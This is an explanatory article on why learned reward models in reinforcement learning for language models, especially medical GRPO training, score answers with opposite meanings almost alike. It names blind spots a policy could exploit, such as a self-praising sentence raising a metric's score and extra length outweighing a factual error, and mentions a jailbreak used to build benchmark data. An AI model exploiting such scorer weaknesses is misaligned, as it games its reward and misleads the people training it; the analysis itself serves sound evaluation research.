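# Insensitivity of learned reward models to differences of meaning in open-ended answers

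## How a free-text answer becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) produces answers, a program gives each one a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes answers with high rewards more likely. For arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, a short program can compare the final answer with a key. Open-ended questions allow many correct wordings, so researchers often use a second trained model to produce the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes this distinction between rewards from rules, such as correctness checks and format constraints, and rewards from models with learned parameters.

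A learned semantic reward is a number that a trained model computes, meant to reflect what an answer means regardless of its wording. A known weakness of these rewards is insensitivity, where two answers that differ in an important way, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", can get almost the same number. This matters because the policy learns from the differences between rewards.

### One question and four answers

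Suppose a training question asks what a chest X-ray shows. The correct answer stored in the dataset, called the reference answer, is "There is a left pneumothorax". A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall. The table lists four answers from the policy, with three possible scores for each. The word overlaps are exact counts, but the similarity scores are invented for illustration.

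| Answer | Fault | Word overlap | Similarity score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pleural space contains air | none (paraphrase) | 0.2 | 0.94 | 1 |
| There is no left pneumothorax | negated | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |
| There is a right pneumothorax | wrong side | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |
| There is a chest abnormality | vague | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0 |

A useful reward must be clearly higher for the paraphrase than for the other three answers. Whether it should also be higher for the vague answer than for the two false ones is a matter of judgement. A clinician might well prefer the vague answer, because a doctor who acted on the wrong-side answer could put a drain into the healthy side of the chest.

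Exact match, the simplest rule, gives a reward of 1 only if the answer and the reference are the same string. All four answers get 0, including the correct one. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, rejects exact match because a correct response may be a full sentence, an abbreviation, a synonym or an equivalent medical phrase.

Word overlap gives partial credit for matching the reference's words rather than its meaning. In their simplest forms, BLEU-1 is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. Every text in the example has five words, so the two measures agree. The paraphrase shares only "left" with the reference and scores 0.2, the lowest of the four. The negated answer and the wrong-side answer each differ from the reference by one word and score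 0.8. Training on this score would teach the policy to copy the reference's phrasing, and would reward naming the correct side no more than matching "there" or "is".

Researchers still use overlap because it gives partial credit. *Adaptive Reinforcement for Open-ended Medical Reasoning via Semantic-Guided Reward Collapse Mitigation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 in its reward because the policy's answers are far from the references early in training, and exact match would score almost all of them zero.

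### Four kinds of learned scorer

A similarity reward measures how close an answer is to the reference answer. The scorer uses a neural network to turn text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related uses. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares each token (a word or piece of a word) in one text with each token in the other, using embeddings that depend on context. Alternatively, a scorer can compute one embedding for each whole sentence and take the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Liu and colleagues combine both measures, using embedding models trained partly on biomedical text.

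Checkers assess an answer one claim at a time. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a system that splits the policy's draft answer into sentences and pairs each one with retrieved medical text. A classifier then labels the evidence as entailing the claim, contradicting it, or neutral towards it. The classifier was trained on MedNLI, which pairs sentences from hospital discharge summaries with hypotheses written by physicians, and it labels 84.1% of the 1,422 test pairs correctly. Training code can turn such labels into a reward, for instance by counting the entailed claims.

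If the evidence in the example were "There is a left pneumothorax", a perfect checker would label the negated answer a contradiction. But it would label the vague answer entailed, because a pneumothorax is a chest abnormality. The wrong-side answer would strictly be neutral, since a patient can have a pneumothorax on both sides. So even a perfect checker's labels are not enough to judge whether an answer is good.

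A preference-trained reward model needs no reference answer. People compare or rank several responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts a network until it tends to give the preferred response a higher score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discretizing Reward Models* that these scores are typically continuous, whereas a rule-based check typically returns pass or fail. A continuous score can reflect partial progress, but it can also reflect differences unrelated to quality.

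Graders are language models prompted to score an answer, with or without a rubric (a list of points to look for). *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as a grader, with a simple prompt that contains the policy's response and the reference answer, along with instructions to output "True" if the response is correct and "False" otherwise.

Graders of this type agree well with people on ordinary samples. In *Verification Mirage*, where the grader evaluates answers but supplies no training reward, an expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 answers. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 sampled cases, in which GPT-4o graded 96% of diagnoses accurately but only 84% of treatment plans, where one disease can have several acceptable treatments. Neither sample concentrates on near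 misses, such as "left" in place of "right", so these figures are fairly weak evidence of whether graders detect such differences.

### One step of GRPO

Both Liu and colleagues and *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead estimates it by averaging the rewards of several answers to the same question.

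A step begins with sampling. For one question the policy produces a group of $G$ answers, or rollouts: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 8 in the medical experiments of Liu and colleagues, 4 in the example here. The scorer then gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, and the training code converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards within the group, or the spread for short. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including both "no" and "pneumothorax" in the negated answer. To keep the update small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a fixed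 reference model.

With the similarity scores from the example, the mean is 0.93 and the spread is about 0.029. The paraphrase gets an advantage of +0.34, the negated and wrong-side answers get +0.69 each, and the vague answer gets −1.72. The update therefore reinforces each false answer about twice as strongly as the correct one, although their similarity scores differ by only 0.01. A correct True/False grader would give +1.73 to the paraphrase and −0.58 to each of the others.

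Dividing by the spread means that the advantages would be the same if all the gaps between the scores were ten times larger. Near-equal scores can therefore still produce a strong update, and its direction depends on very small differences that may be noise.

If the scores are exactly equal, however, the formula divides zero by zero. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* adds one millionth to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero when the scores tie and changes almost nothing otherwise. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the policy update, instead sets a minimum value for the denominator. A minimum of 0.1 would cut the advantages in the example to less than a third of their size, so this coding choice can determine whether near-ties lead to full-sized updates or much smaller ones.

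### Composite rewards

Many systems don't use a learned score alone. A composite reward is a weighted sum of several rewards, and the one that Liu and colleagues use has three parts:

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{text}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{semantic}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The text part of the reward is the average of BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1. The semantic part is based on a weighted sum of BERTScore (0.2) and cosine similarity (0.8), and the proposed method rescales these scores before adding them. The format part checks that the reasoning and the final answer are inside the required tags.

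If the similarity scores in the example are used without rescaling and all four answers pass the format check, the composite rewards are 0.656 for the paraphrase, 0.900 each for the negated and wrong-side answers, and 0.792 for the vague one. The paraphrase gets an advantage of −1.56, the lowest in the group, although its advantage was positive when computed from similarity alone. The format part doesn't affect the advantages, because it adds the same 0.2 to every answer's reward.

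The text and semantic parts have equal weights, but word overlap has a spread of about 0.245 and the similarity scores only about 0.029. Overlap therefore varies more than eight times as much and largely determines the result. Liu and colleagues argue that insensitivity does harm mainly because the other parts of the reward outweigh a semantic score that barely varies. This argument is stronger than the simpler claim that low spread weakens the learning signal, because the division in GRPO largely offsets that weakness when there is only one reward.

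### Insensitivity and oversensitivity

Insensitivity has an opposite. A scorer is oversensitive if it gives different scores to answers that are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two faults separately. They assume that each answer $a$ has a true utility $u(a)$, a whole number, so that equally good answers fall into the same class, and they choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ below which a gap between rewards counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than the tolerance:

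$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers tie:

$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = 1 - P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| > \epsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Suppose a clinician marks the paraphrase correct and the other three answers equally wrong, and the tolerance is 0.02. Three pairs contain a better and a worse answer. The similarity score separates the paraphrase from the vague answer (0.94 against 0.88) but not from the negated or wrong-side answer, so discriminative ability is 1/3. The other three pairs contain two equally wrong answers. The negated and wrong-side answers tie, but the vague answer scores 0.07 lower than each of them, so specificity is also 1/3.

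These numbers depend on two human choices, the clinician's ranking and the tolerance. If the clinician ranks the vague answer above the two false ones, there are five unequal pairs and one equal pair. The scores order one of the unequal pairs correctly and tie the equal pair, so discriminative ability is 20% and specificity is 100%. At a tolerance of 0.1, every pair ties, so discriminative ability is zero and specificity is 100% however the clinician ranks the vague answer. A scorer that gave every answer the same number would also have a specificity of 100%, so specificity means little by itself.

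Low discriminative ability can also come from two different faults. The similarity score puts the paraphrase 0.01 below the negated answer, a near-tie that counts as insensitivity. Word overlap puts it 0.6 below, which is a misranking. Which fault a gap counts as depends on the scale. In their benchmark tests, Viswanathan and colleagues rescale the rewards for each prompt and set the tolerance for ties at a tenth of the variation among that prompt's answers. By that standard, the 0.01 gap is a small preference for the wrong answer rather than a tie, because the four scores vary so little. GRPO treats the gap the same way because it divides by the spread of the scores.

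Real reward models show oversensitivity even on trivial questions. Viswanathan and colleagues scored eight answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", six of them correct. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both men won a title that year. Farah even scored below Jack Sock (−18.8), who did not win one. At a tolerance of 3, the model had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. Standard evaluations of reward models would mostly miss this oversensitivity because they typically assume that one response is better than the rest.

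### Three meanings of "reward collapse"

Papers use the term "reward collapse" for three different problems, and only the one that Liu and colleagues describe is insensitivity. In their paper, revised in April 2026, the term means that answers with different meanings get nearly identical scores.

They cite *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) for the term, but that paper describes a different fault. It reports that when reward models are trained on preference rankings, late in training the distribution of rewards becomes the same for every prompt. The distribution should vary, because a request for a short story should allow many grades of quality, while a factual question should mostly produce high or low scores. But the shared distribution can still be wide, so a reward model with this fault could give the paraphrase and the negated answer very different scores.

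Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, uses "semantic reward collapse" to mean that training merges different kinds of human dissatisfaction into one number. A person may dislike an answer because it is false, slow, badly formatted or uncertain, and the number does not record which. On this view, equal low scores for the vague answer and the negated answer would be a symptom of the merging, since one is unhelpful and the other is false. Under the clinician's right-or-wrong marking, the same scores count as perfect specificity. Parris suspects that the merging encourages models to hide their uncertainty, and proposes separate reward channels as a remedy. The paper contains no experiment and says its idea "may prove useful, irrelevant, or wrong".

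## Why different answers get nearly the same score

Each kind of scorer is insensitive for a different reason. BERTScore averages over words, so one decisive word has little effect on the score. Sentence embeddings mostly reflect topic. Preference-trained reward models depend on which differences the human raters noticed. Graders can assign only a few distinct scores.

### How BERTScore matches words

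Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to fix a flaw in scoring by word overlap. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore gives credit for near matches, so "imported" can get most of the credit that an exact match with "foreign" would get.

A language model, RoBERTa-large for English, first turns every token of the reference and the answer into a vector of length one. The inner product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity. The program then finds, for each reference token, the most similar token in the answer. This is a greedy match, because several tokens may share one partner. The average of these best similarities is the recall, the same average taken from the answer's side is the precision, and F1 combines them. If the reference has $m$ tokens, the answer has $n$, and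 $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between token $i$ of the reference and token $j$ of the answer, then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In this example, the reference is "no evidence of pneumothorax", the answer is "evidence of pneumothorax", and each word is one token. The similarities are invented for illustration. The three shared words each match at 0.97. The word "no" is missing from the answer, but it is still matched to the most similar word there, at 0.80. Precision is then 0.97, recall is (0.80 + 3 × 0.97)/4 = 0.9275, and F1 is about 0.95, although the answer states the opposite of the reference.

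A correct paraphrase can score lower than the false answer. "The pleural space is free of air" shares only the word "of" with the reference. If its best matches average 0.88 in both directions, its F1 is 0.88, and the false answer scores 0.07 higher. This wrong ranking is a more serious fault than a narrow gap because rescaling the scores cannot fix it.

The vectors do depend on context, so "pneumothorax" after "no evidence of" gets a slightly different vector from "pneumothorax" after "evidence of". This is why the shared words in the example match at 0.97 rather than 1. Zhang and colleagues also found BERTScore more robust than earlier metrics on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. That is an advantage over BLEU, although BLEU performs poorly on such pairs.

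BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight, which can raise the score of a false answer that differs from the reference by a negation. Each word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. Suppose "no", "evidence" and "of" each occur in half of the references and "pneumothorax" in one in a hundred. The F1 of the false answer then rises from 0.95 to 0.96, because "no" is common in radiology reports and so gets less weight.

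Answers that swap left and right probably get similar scores for a related reason. Developers usually train the underlying language models to predict missing words, and "left" and "right" fit equally well into "there is a ___ pneumothorax". Such training does little to separate the model's representations of the two words.

### Crowded embeddings and rescaled scores

A similarity of 0.80 for a word without a counterpart is realistic for RoBERTa. *Pre-Training a Graph Recurrent Network for Language Representation* (2022) compares 5,000 random tokens with one another and shows that RoBERTa's similarities are concentrated between about 0.8 and 1. This crowding is called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that word vectors from BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 occupy a narrow cone in almost every layer, and that any two words in GPT-2's last layer have, on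 average, an almost perfect cosine similarity. The degree of anisotropy varies by model. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) gives an average similarity between vocabulary tokens of 0.743 for the embedding model e5-base and 0.336 for a model of the nomic-embed family.

A simple model shows what crowding does to a score. Suppose every vector contains the same shared component, which contributes $c$ to every cosine, and the rest of the vector carries the meaning, with similarity $s$. The cosine is then

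$$\cos = c + (1-c)\,s$$

With $c = 0.8$, two unrelated texts ($s = 0$) score 0.8, and a difference of 0.5 in meaning changes the score by only 0.1.

Baseline rescaling undoes this compression. Zhang and colleagues compute the average BERTScore $b$ of a million pairs of random sentences and replace each score $F$ with $(F-b)/(1-b)$. With an illustrative baseline of 0.85, the false answer in the pneumothorax example goes from 0.95 to 0.67 and the correct paraphrase from 0.88 to 0.20. The gap is now easy to see, but the false answer still scores higher. Zhang and colleagues offer the rescaling only to make scores more readable and point out that it doesn't change the ranking. If BERTScore is the only reward, rescaling doesn't change GRPO's advantages either, because dividing by the spread cancels it. In a composite reward, it increases BERTScore's weight relative to the other rewards.

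The same limit applies to more flexible corrections. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six embedding models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.763 (out of 1) with one model and 0.189 with another. Tacheny then fitted an increasing function for each model, which brought the scores close to the human ratings. Such a function can make two different scores equal, but it can't reverse their order.

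His results also suggest that a narrow band of scores does not prove insensitivity. E5-base gave 82.6% of the test pairs a score of 0.8 or more, while people rated only 24.5% of them that high. Yet of the six models, e5-base had the highest rank correlation with human ratings on these pairs, at 0.864.

Another form of crowding can damage the order. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a few "rogue" dimensions with very large values account for most of the cosine between any two tokens. If those dimensions vary from text to text for reasons unrelated to meaning, they add noise to every comparison. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 encoders and counted an encoder as crowded if a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. On the nine crowded encoders, comparing the rank order of the vectors' entries agreed better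 with human labels than cosine did, by an average of 0.053 in rank correlation. On the other ten, no alternative to cosine gave a usable gain. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine regained most of its lost agreement with the labels.

RoBERTa was among the encoders whose vectors were crowded together. This suggests a problem for BERTScore, although Parupudi tested whole-sentence vectors and BERTScore compares token vectors. Most embedding models fine-tuned for similarity had well-spread vectors, but these models also fail to separate sentences from their negations, so crowding can't be the whole explanation.

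### What sentence embeddings learn

Developers usually fine-tune a sentence encoder on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer. This training moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and the vectors of unrelated texts apart. Paired texts share a topic, and whether one contradicts the other matters much less for this training.

Human similarity ratings have a similar bias. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points to the rating scale used in STSB, a standard benchmark. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, texts on different topics score 0, texts on the same topic score 0.2, and texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information score 0.6. A rater could fairly give "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" a 0.6. An embedding model that gave the pair the same score would match the benchmark but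 be useless as a reward for that question.

Cao illustrates the result with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated a paraphrase of it 0.96 for similarity, but eight of nine recent embedding models scored the headline's negation as closer to it than the paraphrase (gte-base gave them 0.94 and 0.82), and the ninth scored the two equally. Over the benchmark's closest paraphrases, however, the models ranked the paraphrase above the negation about 77% of the time. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) gives an example closer to reward scoring, comparing a reference answer with a model's answer and with the reference's negation. The model's answer was closest to the reference, and the negation was second.

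The vectors do contain the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. For two vectors of length one at distance $d$, the cosine is $1 - d^2/2$, so a distance of 0.31 gives a cosine of 0.95. Because the distance is squared, a moderate and systematic shift barely lowers the score.

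Encoders can also lose track of what a negation applies to. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), a study of models that match text with audio, moving the negation from one sound to another changed the text's vector less than swapping one of the sounds did. Encoders might similarly fail to separate "effusion but no pneumothorax" from "pneumothorax but no effusion", which name the same two findings but call for different treatment. The study did not test medical text, so this is only a plausible guess.

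Changing the training or the comparison helps, as we would expect if the information is present. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, which significantly improved sensitivity to negation without retraining the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on contrasting triples of sentences written by a language model made encoders handle negation and hedged wording more reliably.

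For the cosine part of the medical reward described in the first section, Liu and colleagues use a version of BioBERT whose name lists its training sets, including STSB and MedNLI, which contains contradictory sentence pairs. It may therefore distinguish a finding from its negation better than the general-purpose models that Cao tested. The BERTScore part uses PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model without such fine-tuning.

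### One wrong fact in a long answer

Averaging does more harm as answers get longer. Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, all of which match the reference at 0.97 except for one wrong token at 0.80. The average is

$$0.97 - \frac{0.17}{n}$$

The error lowers the average score by 0.043 in an answer of four tokens, 0.0085 in one of 20 and 0.0017 in one of 100. Harmlessly replacing five words in the 100-token answer with synonyms that match at 0.90 lowers the average by 0.0035, about twice as much as the error does. A policy trained on this score would gain more from copying the reference's wording than from getting the fact right.

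Embeddings of whole sentences show the same effect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a sentence of more than 40 words about additional funding for a grant programme. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Scoring an answer claim by claim reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a checker labels 19 of 20 claims as entailed and the reward is the share of entailed claims, the answer gets 0.95, even if the remaining claim gives a dose ten times too high. The average gives this error the same weight as any other, even though it outweighs everything else in the answer. To reflect that in the score, someone has to write a rule that treats some claims as decisive.

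### What preference training separates

Preference-trained reward models don't compare an answer with a reference, so crowded similarity scores are not their problem. Their training usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

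The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which falls as the preferred answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, the average loss is lowest when $r_a - r_b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

The gap therefore measures how consistently raters preferred one answer, not how much the difference matters. If 90% of raters prefer the more fluent of two answers, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2. If a chest X-ray report names the wrong side and only 55% of raters prefer the correct version, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.2. A fluent answer with such an error can then score higher than a clumsy correct one. If the training data contains no pairs that differ only in "left" and "right", the loss doesn't directly set the gap between such answers, and the gap depends on how the network generalizes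 from other pairs.

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* proves a theorem about reward models trained on rankings of several answers to each prompt. The loss adds up the log-sigmoid term for every pair of answers, and rewards are limited to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. If the network is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately, the rewards that minimize the loss depend only on each answer's rank. This result is easy to mistake for an explanation of insensitivity.

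With three ranked answers, raising the top answer's reward always increases the training objective, so that reward goes to 1. Lowering the bottom answer's reward does too, so it goes to 0. The middle answer's reward goes to 0.5 because the log-sigmoid has diminishing returns, which makes the objective highest when the middle reward is equally far from the other two. The prompt doesn't affect this calculation, so three equally charming short stories, once ranked, get 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do one true answer and two false ones.

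The theorem is about prompts, not differences of meaning between answers. If anything, it suggests oversensitivity, as with the three short stories, because the loss pushes the scores of ranked answers to the same prompt as far apart as the range allows. The theorem also applies to models trained on rankings, whereas Liu and colleagues worry about BERTScore and cosine similarity.

### Ties on graders' scales

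In practice, a grader that must answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 uses fewer than five scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models rate pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, scoring each response separately and without a reference answer. The preferred response nearly always scored high, but the rejected one scored only slightly lower. Two of the stronger graders gave rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

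Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred response scored strictly higher than the other and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between the two figures is the share of ties. The table shows results for three of the graders as percentages of pairs, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard.

| Grader | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
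| Llama3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

On the five-point scale, each of the 12 graders gave tied scores to between 42% and 69% of pairs. Some of these ties may be fair, since GPT-4 had to prefer one response even when both were about equally good. The ten-point scale produced fewer ties for every grader, but also more pairs ranked in the wrong order. A finer scale helps only if the grader can tell the answers apart. For InternLM2.5, the numbers of correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs grew by almost the same amount, about as expected from random guessing. When Llama3 70B broke a tie, it usually ranked the pair correctly.

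The evidence on which grading scale is best is mixed. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement between graders and people on a scale from 0 to 5, although that scale is coarse. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, the criteria and the grader (GPT-5-mini) fixed and changed only the numbers on the scale. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult open-ended prompts, the average score after conversion to a 100-point scale was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 93.3 with the 0–10 scale. If GPT-5-mini gave only whole numbers, at least 87% of the answers must have received full marks on the 0–5 scale. GPT-5-mini had also written the answers, so the high scores may be partly due to favouritism, or the answers may simply have been good.

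These shifts were larger on tasks where grading takes more judgement. Switching from the 0–5 scale to another scale moved a score by more than 10 points in 19.9% of cases on open-ended and instruction-following tasks, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy figures can also hide ties, depending on how the evaluator counts them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends publishing the share of comparisons in which the grader reached a decision.

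When a language model gives two answers the same whole-number score, the probabilities behind those scores often differ. Before it writes a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible number. Suppose it gives one answer 60% for "4" and 40% for "5", and another answer 60% for "4" and 40% for "3". The most likely score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Girrbach and colleagues found that such averages matched or beat the ten-point scale at picking the preferred response, by up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. The method failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained for grading, because Prometheus did not follow the prompt to output only a number.

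## Tests on pairs of answers built to differ in meaning

The most direct way to test whether a scorer responds to a difference in meaning is to create one on purpose. A researcher writes two edited versions of an answer. One changes the meaning, for example by adding a negation or switching the side of the body, the dose, the drug or the severity, and the other changes only the wording. A sound scorer should score the first version much lower than the original and the second about the same.

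The test needs both edits, because exact match would pass the first half of it and a constant score would pass the second.

### A worked example

In the table, each original answer is the reference, so its similarity to itself is 1. The other scores are made up. Acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol.

| Original | Meaning changed | Score | Meaning kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
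| There is a pneumothorax | There is no pneumothorax | 0.96 | A pneumothorax is present | 0.91 |
| Left pleural effusion | Right pleural effusion | 0.98 | Pleural effusion on the left | 0.93 |
| Give 5 mg of warfarin | Give 50 mg of warfarin | 0.97 | Give 5 milligrams of warfarin | 0.98 |
| Take paracetamol | Take ibuprofen | 0.90 | Take acetaminophen | 0.94 |
| Mild narrowing of the artery | Severe narrowing of the artery | 0.95 | Slight narrowing of the artery | 0.97 |

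The scorer ranks the harmless edit above the harmful one in three of the five rows, so its accuracy is 60%. The average drop is 0.048 for the harmful edits and 0.054 for the harmless ones, so it penalizes rewording slightly more than errors. Discriminative ability with a tolerance of 0.02 requires the harmless edit to score more than 0.02 above the harmful one. Only the drug-name row passes, so the result is 20%.

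Published tests differ in which of these summaries they use. This explains much of their apparent disagreement, especially about negation.

### Similarity metrics

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested BERTScore with German sentences that each had two correct English translations and one or two faulty ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and BERTScore passed if it scored the other correct translation above every faulty one. It passed 75.5% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. BLEU did no better than chance, since 71% of the examples had two faulty translations and random scores would therefore pass about 38% of the time.

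BERTScore was also close to chance (42.9%) on sentences that tested function words, the small grammatical words. It made no mistakes on ambiguous words, where a bad translation usually contains an obviously different content word. These figures are rough because some categories may have had as few as five examples. "No" is also a function word, but the results have no separate category for negation.

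In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested negation as one of 18 ways of damaging texts. They increased the damage step by step, and a metric passed if its average score kept falling. Their list of blind spots does not include negation for BERTScore or any other metric.

Yet *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier studies in which negated sentences kept relatively high scores while other kinds of damage lowered them, and treats this as insensitivity. The two findings are compatible, because a metric that lowers a sentence's score from 0.95 to 0.94 when it is negated would pass a test of the direction of the change but fail a test of its size. In a reward, the size matters whenever other parts of the score can outweigh the change.

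BERTScore failed even by the lenient rule when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries. Its recall fell, as it should, but its precision rose enough to offset the fall. They suspect that different summaries of an article agree more in their opening parts, so the shortened summaries match the references better. BERTScore passed on single translated sentences, where the answer and the reference differed by only a few words. An open-ended medical answer that leaves out its last finding is probably more like the shortened summaries than the translated sentences.

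Learned metrics can also give a high score to a text with no content. UniEval, a metric built on a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave real summaries an average score of 0.864. When He et al. replaced each summary with a sentence describing itself as "a really coherent and consistent summary", the average rose to 0.905. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

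*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of emotional language, compares translations containing one critical error, which distorts the sentiment, with translations containing one non-critical error. Their average scores differed by at most 3 points on any of the three metrics, though the metrics did score nonsense lower. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example of a translation that has "anger" where the reference has "happiness" but still gets a BERTScore of 0.85. That score is hard to interpret without a harmless edit of the same sentence for comparison, because BERTScore values fall in a narrow range.

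Zhang and colleagues themselves noted that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors. It also gave too low a score to "5ft 11in" and "1.80 metres", which are the same height. The metric is prone to both mistakes on doses and measurements in clinical answers, because a wrong number can closely resemble the right one and the same quantity can be written in different units.

A newer design uses several levels of damage to the meaning. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) prompted three open language models to rewrite texts at six levels, from no damage to severe, and used the levels to evaluate seven metrics, including BERTScore. Such a test can check whether a wrong dose lowers the score more than an imprecise one, which a single edit cannot show. But the labels may be inaccurate, since a model may do more or less damage than it was prompted to.

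These tests use translations, news summaries and other general text. They show that the faults exist, but the failure rates may be different for clinical answers scored with a biomedical embedding model.

### One wrong word in a fluent response

Tests of preference-trained reward models usually pair a good response with a bad response to the same prompt, and the reward model passes if it scores the good response higher. *RewardBench* (2024) established this format for chat, reasoning and safety. Many such benchmarks take the good response from a strong language model and the bad one from a weaker model, so a reward model can pass by favoring the stronger model's style, without detecting any error.

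In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having GPT-4o write both responses for most prompts. For chat prompts, they used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts. Each response has three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

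In their opening example, one response correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and another says quantum entanglement but is otherwise identical. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48 and 4.47, respectively. It scored a longer version of the wrong response 4.66.

The benchmark counts the comparison between 4.48 and 4.47 as a success, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. The failure shows up only in the comparison with the longer response, where the extra words raised the score by 0.19, while the error had lowered it by only 0.01.

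This pattern was common among the nearly 40 reward models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of them; random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correct response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

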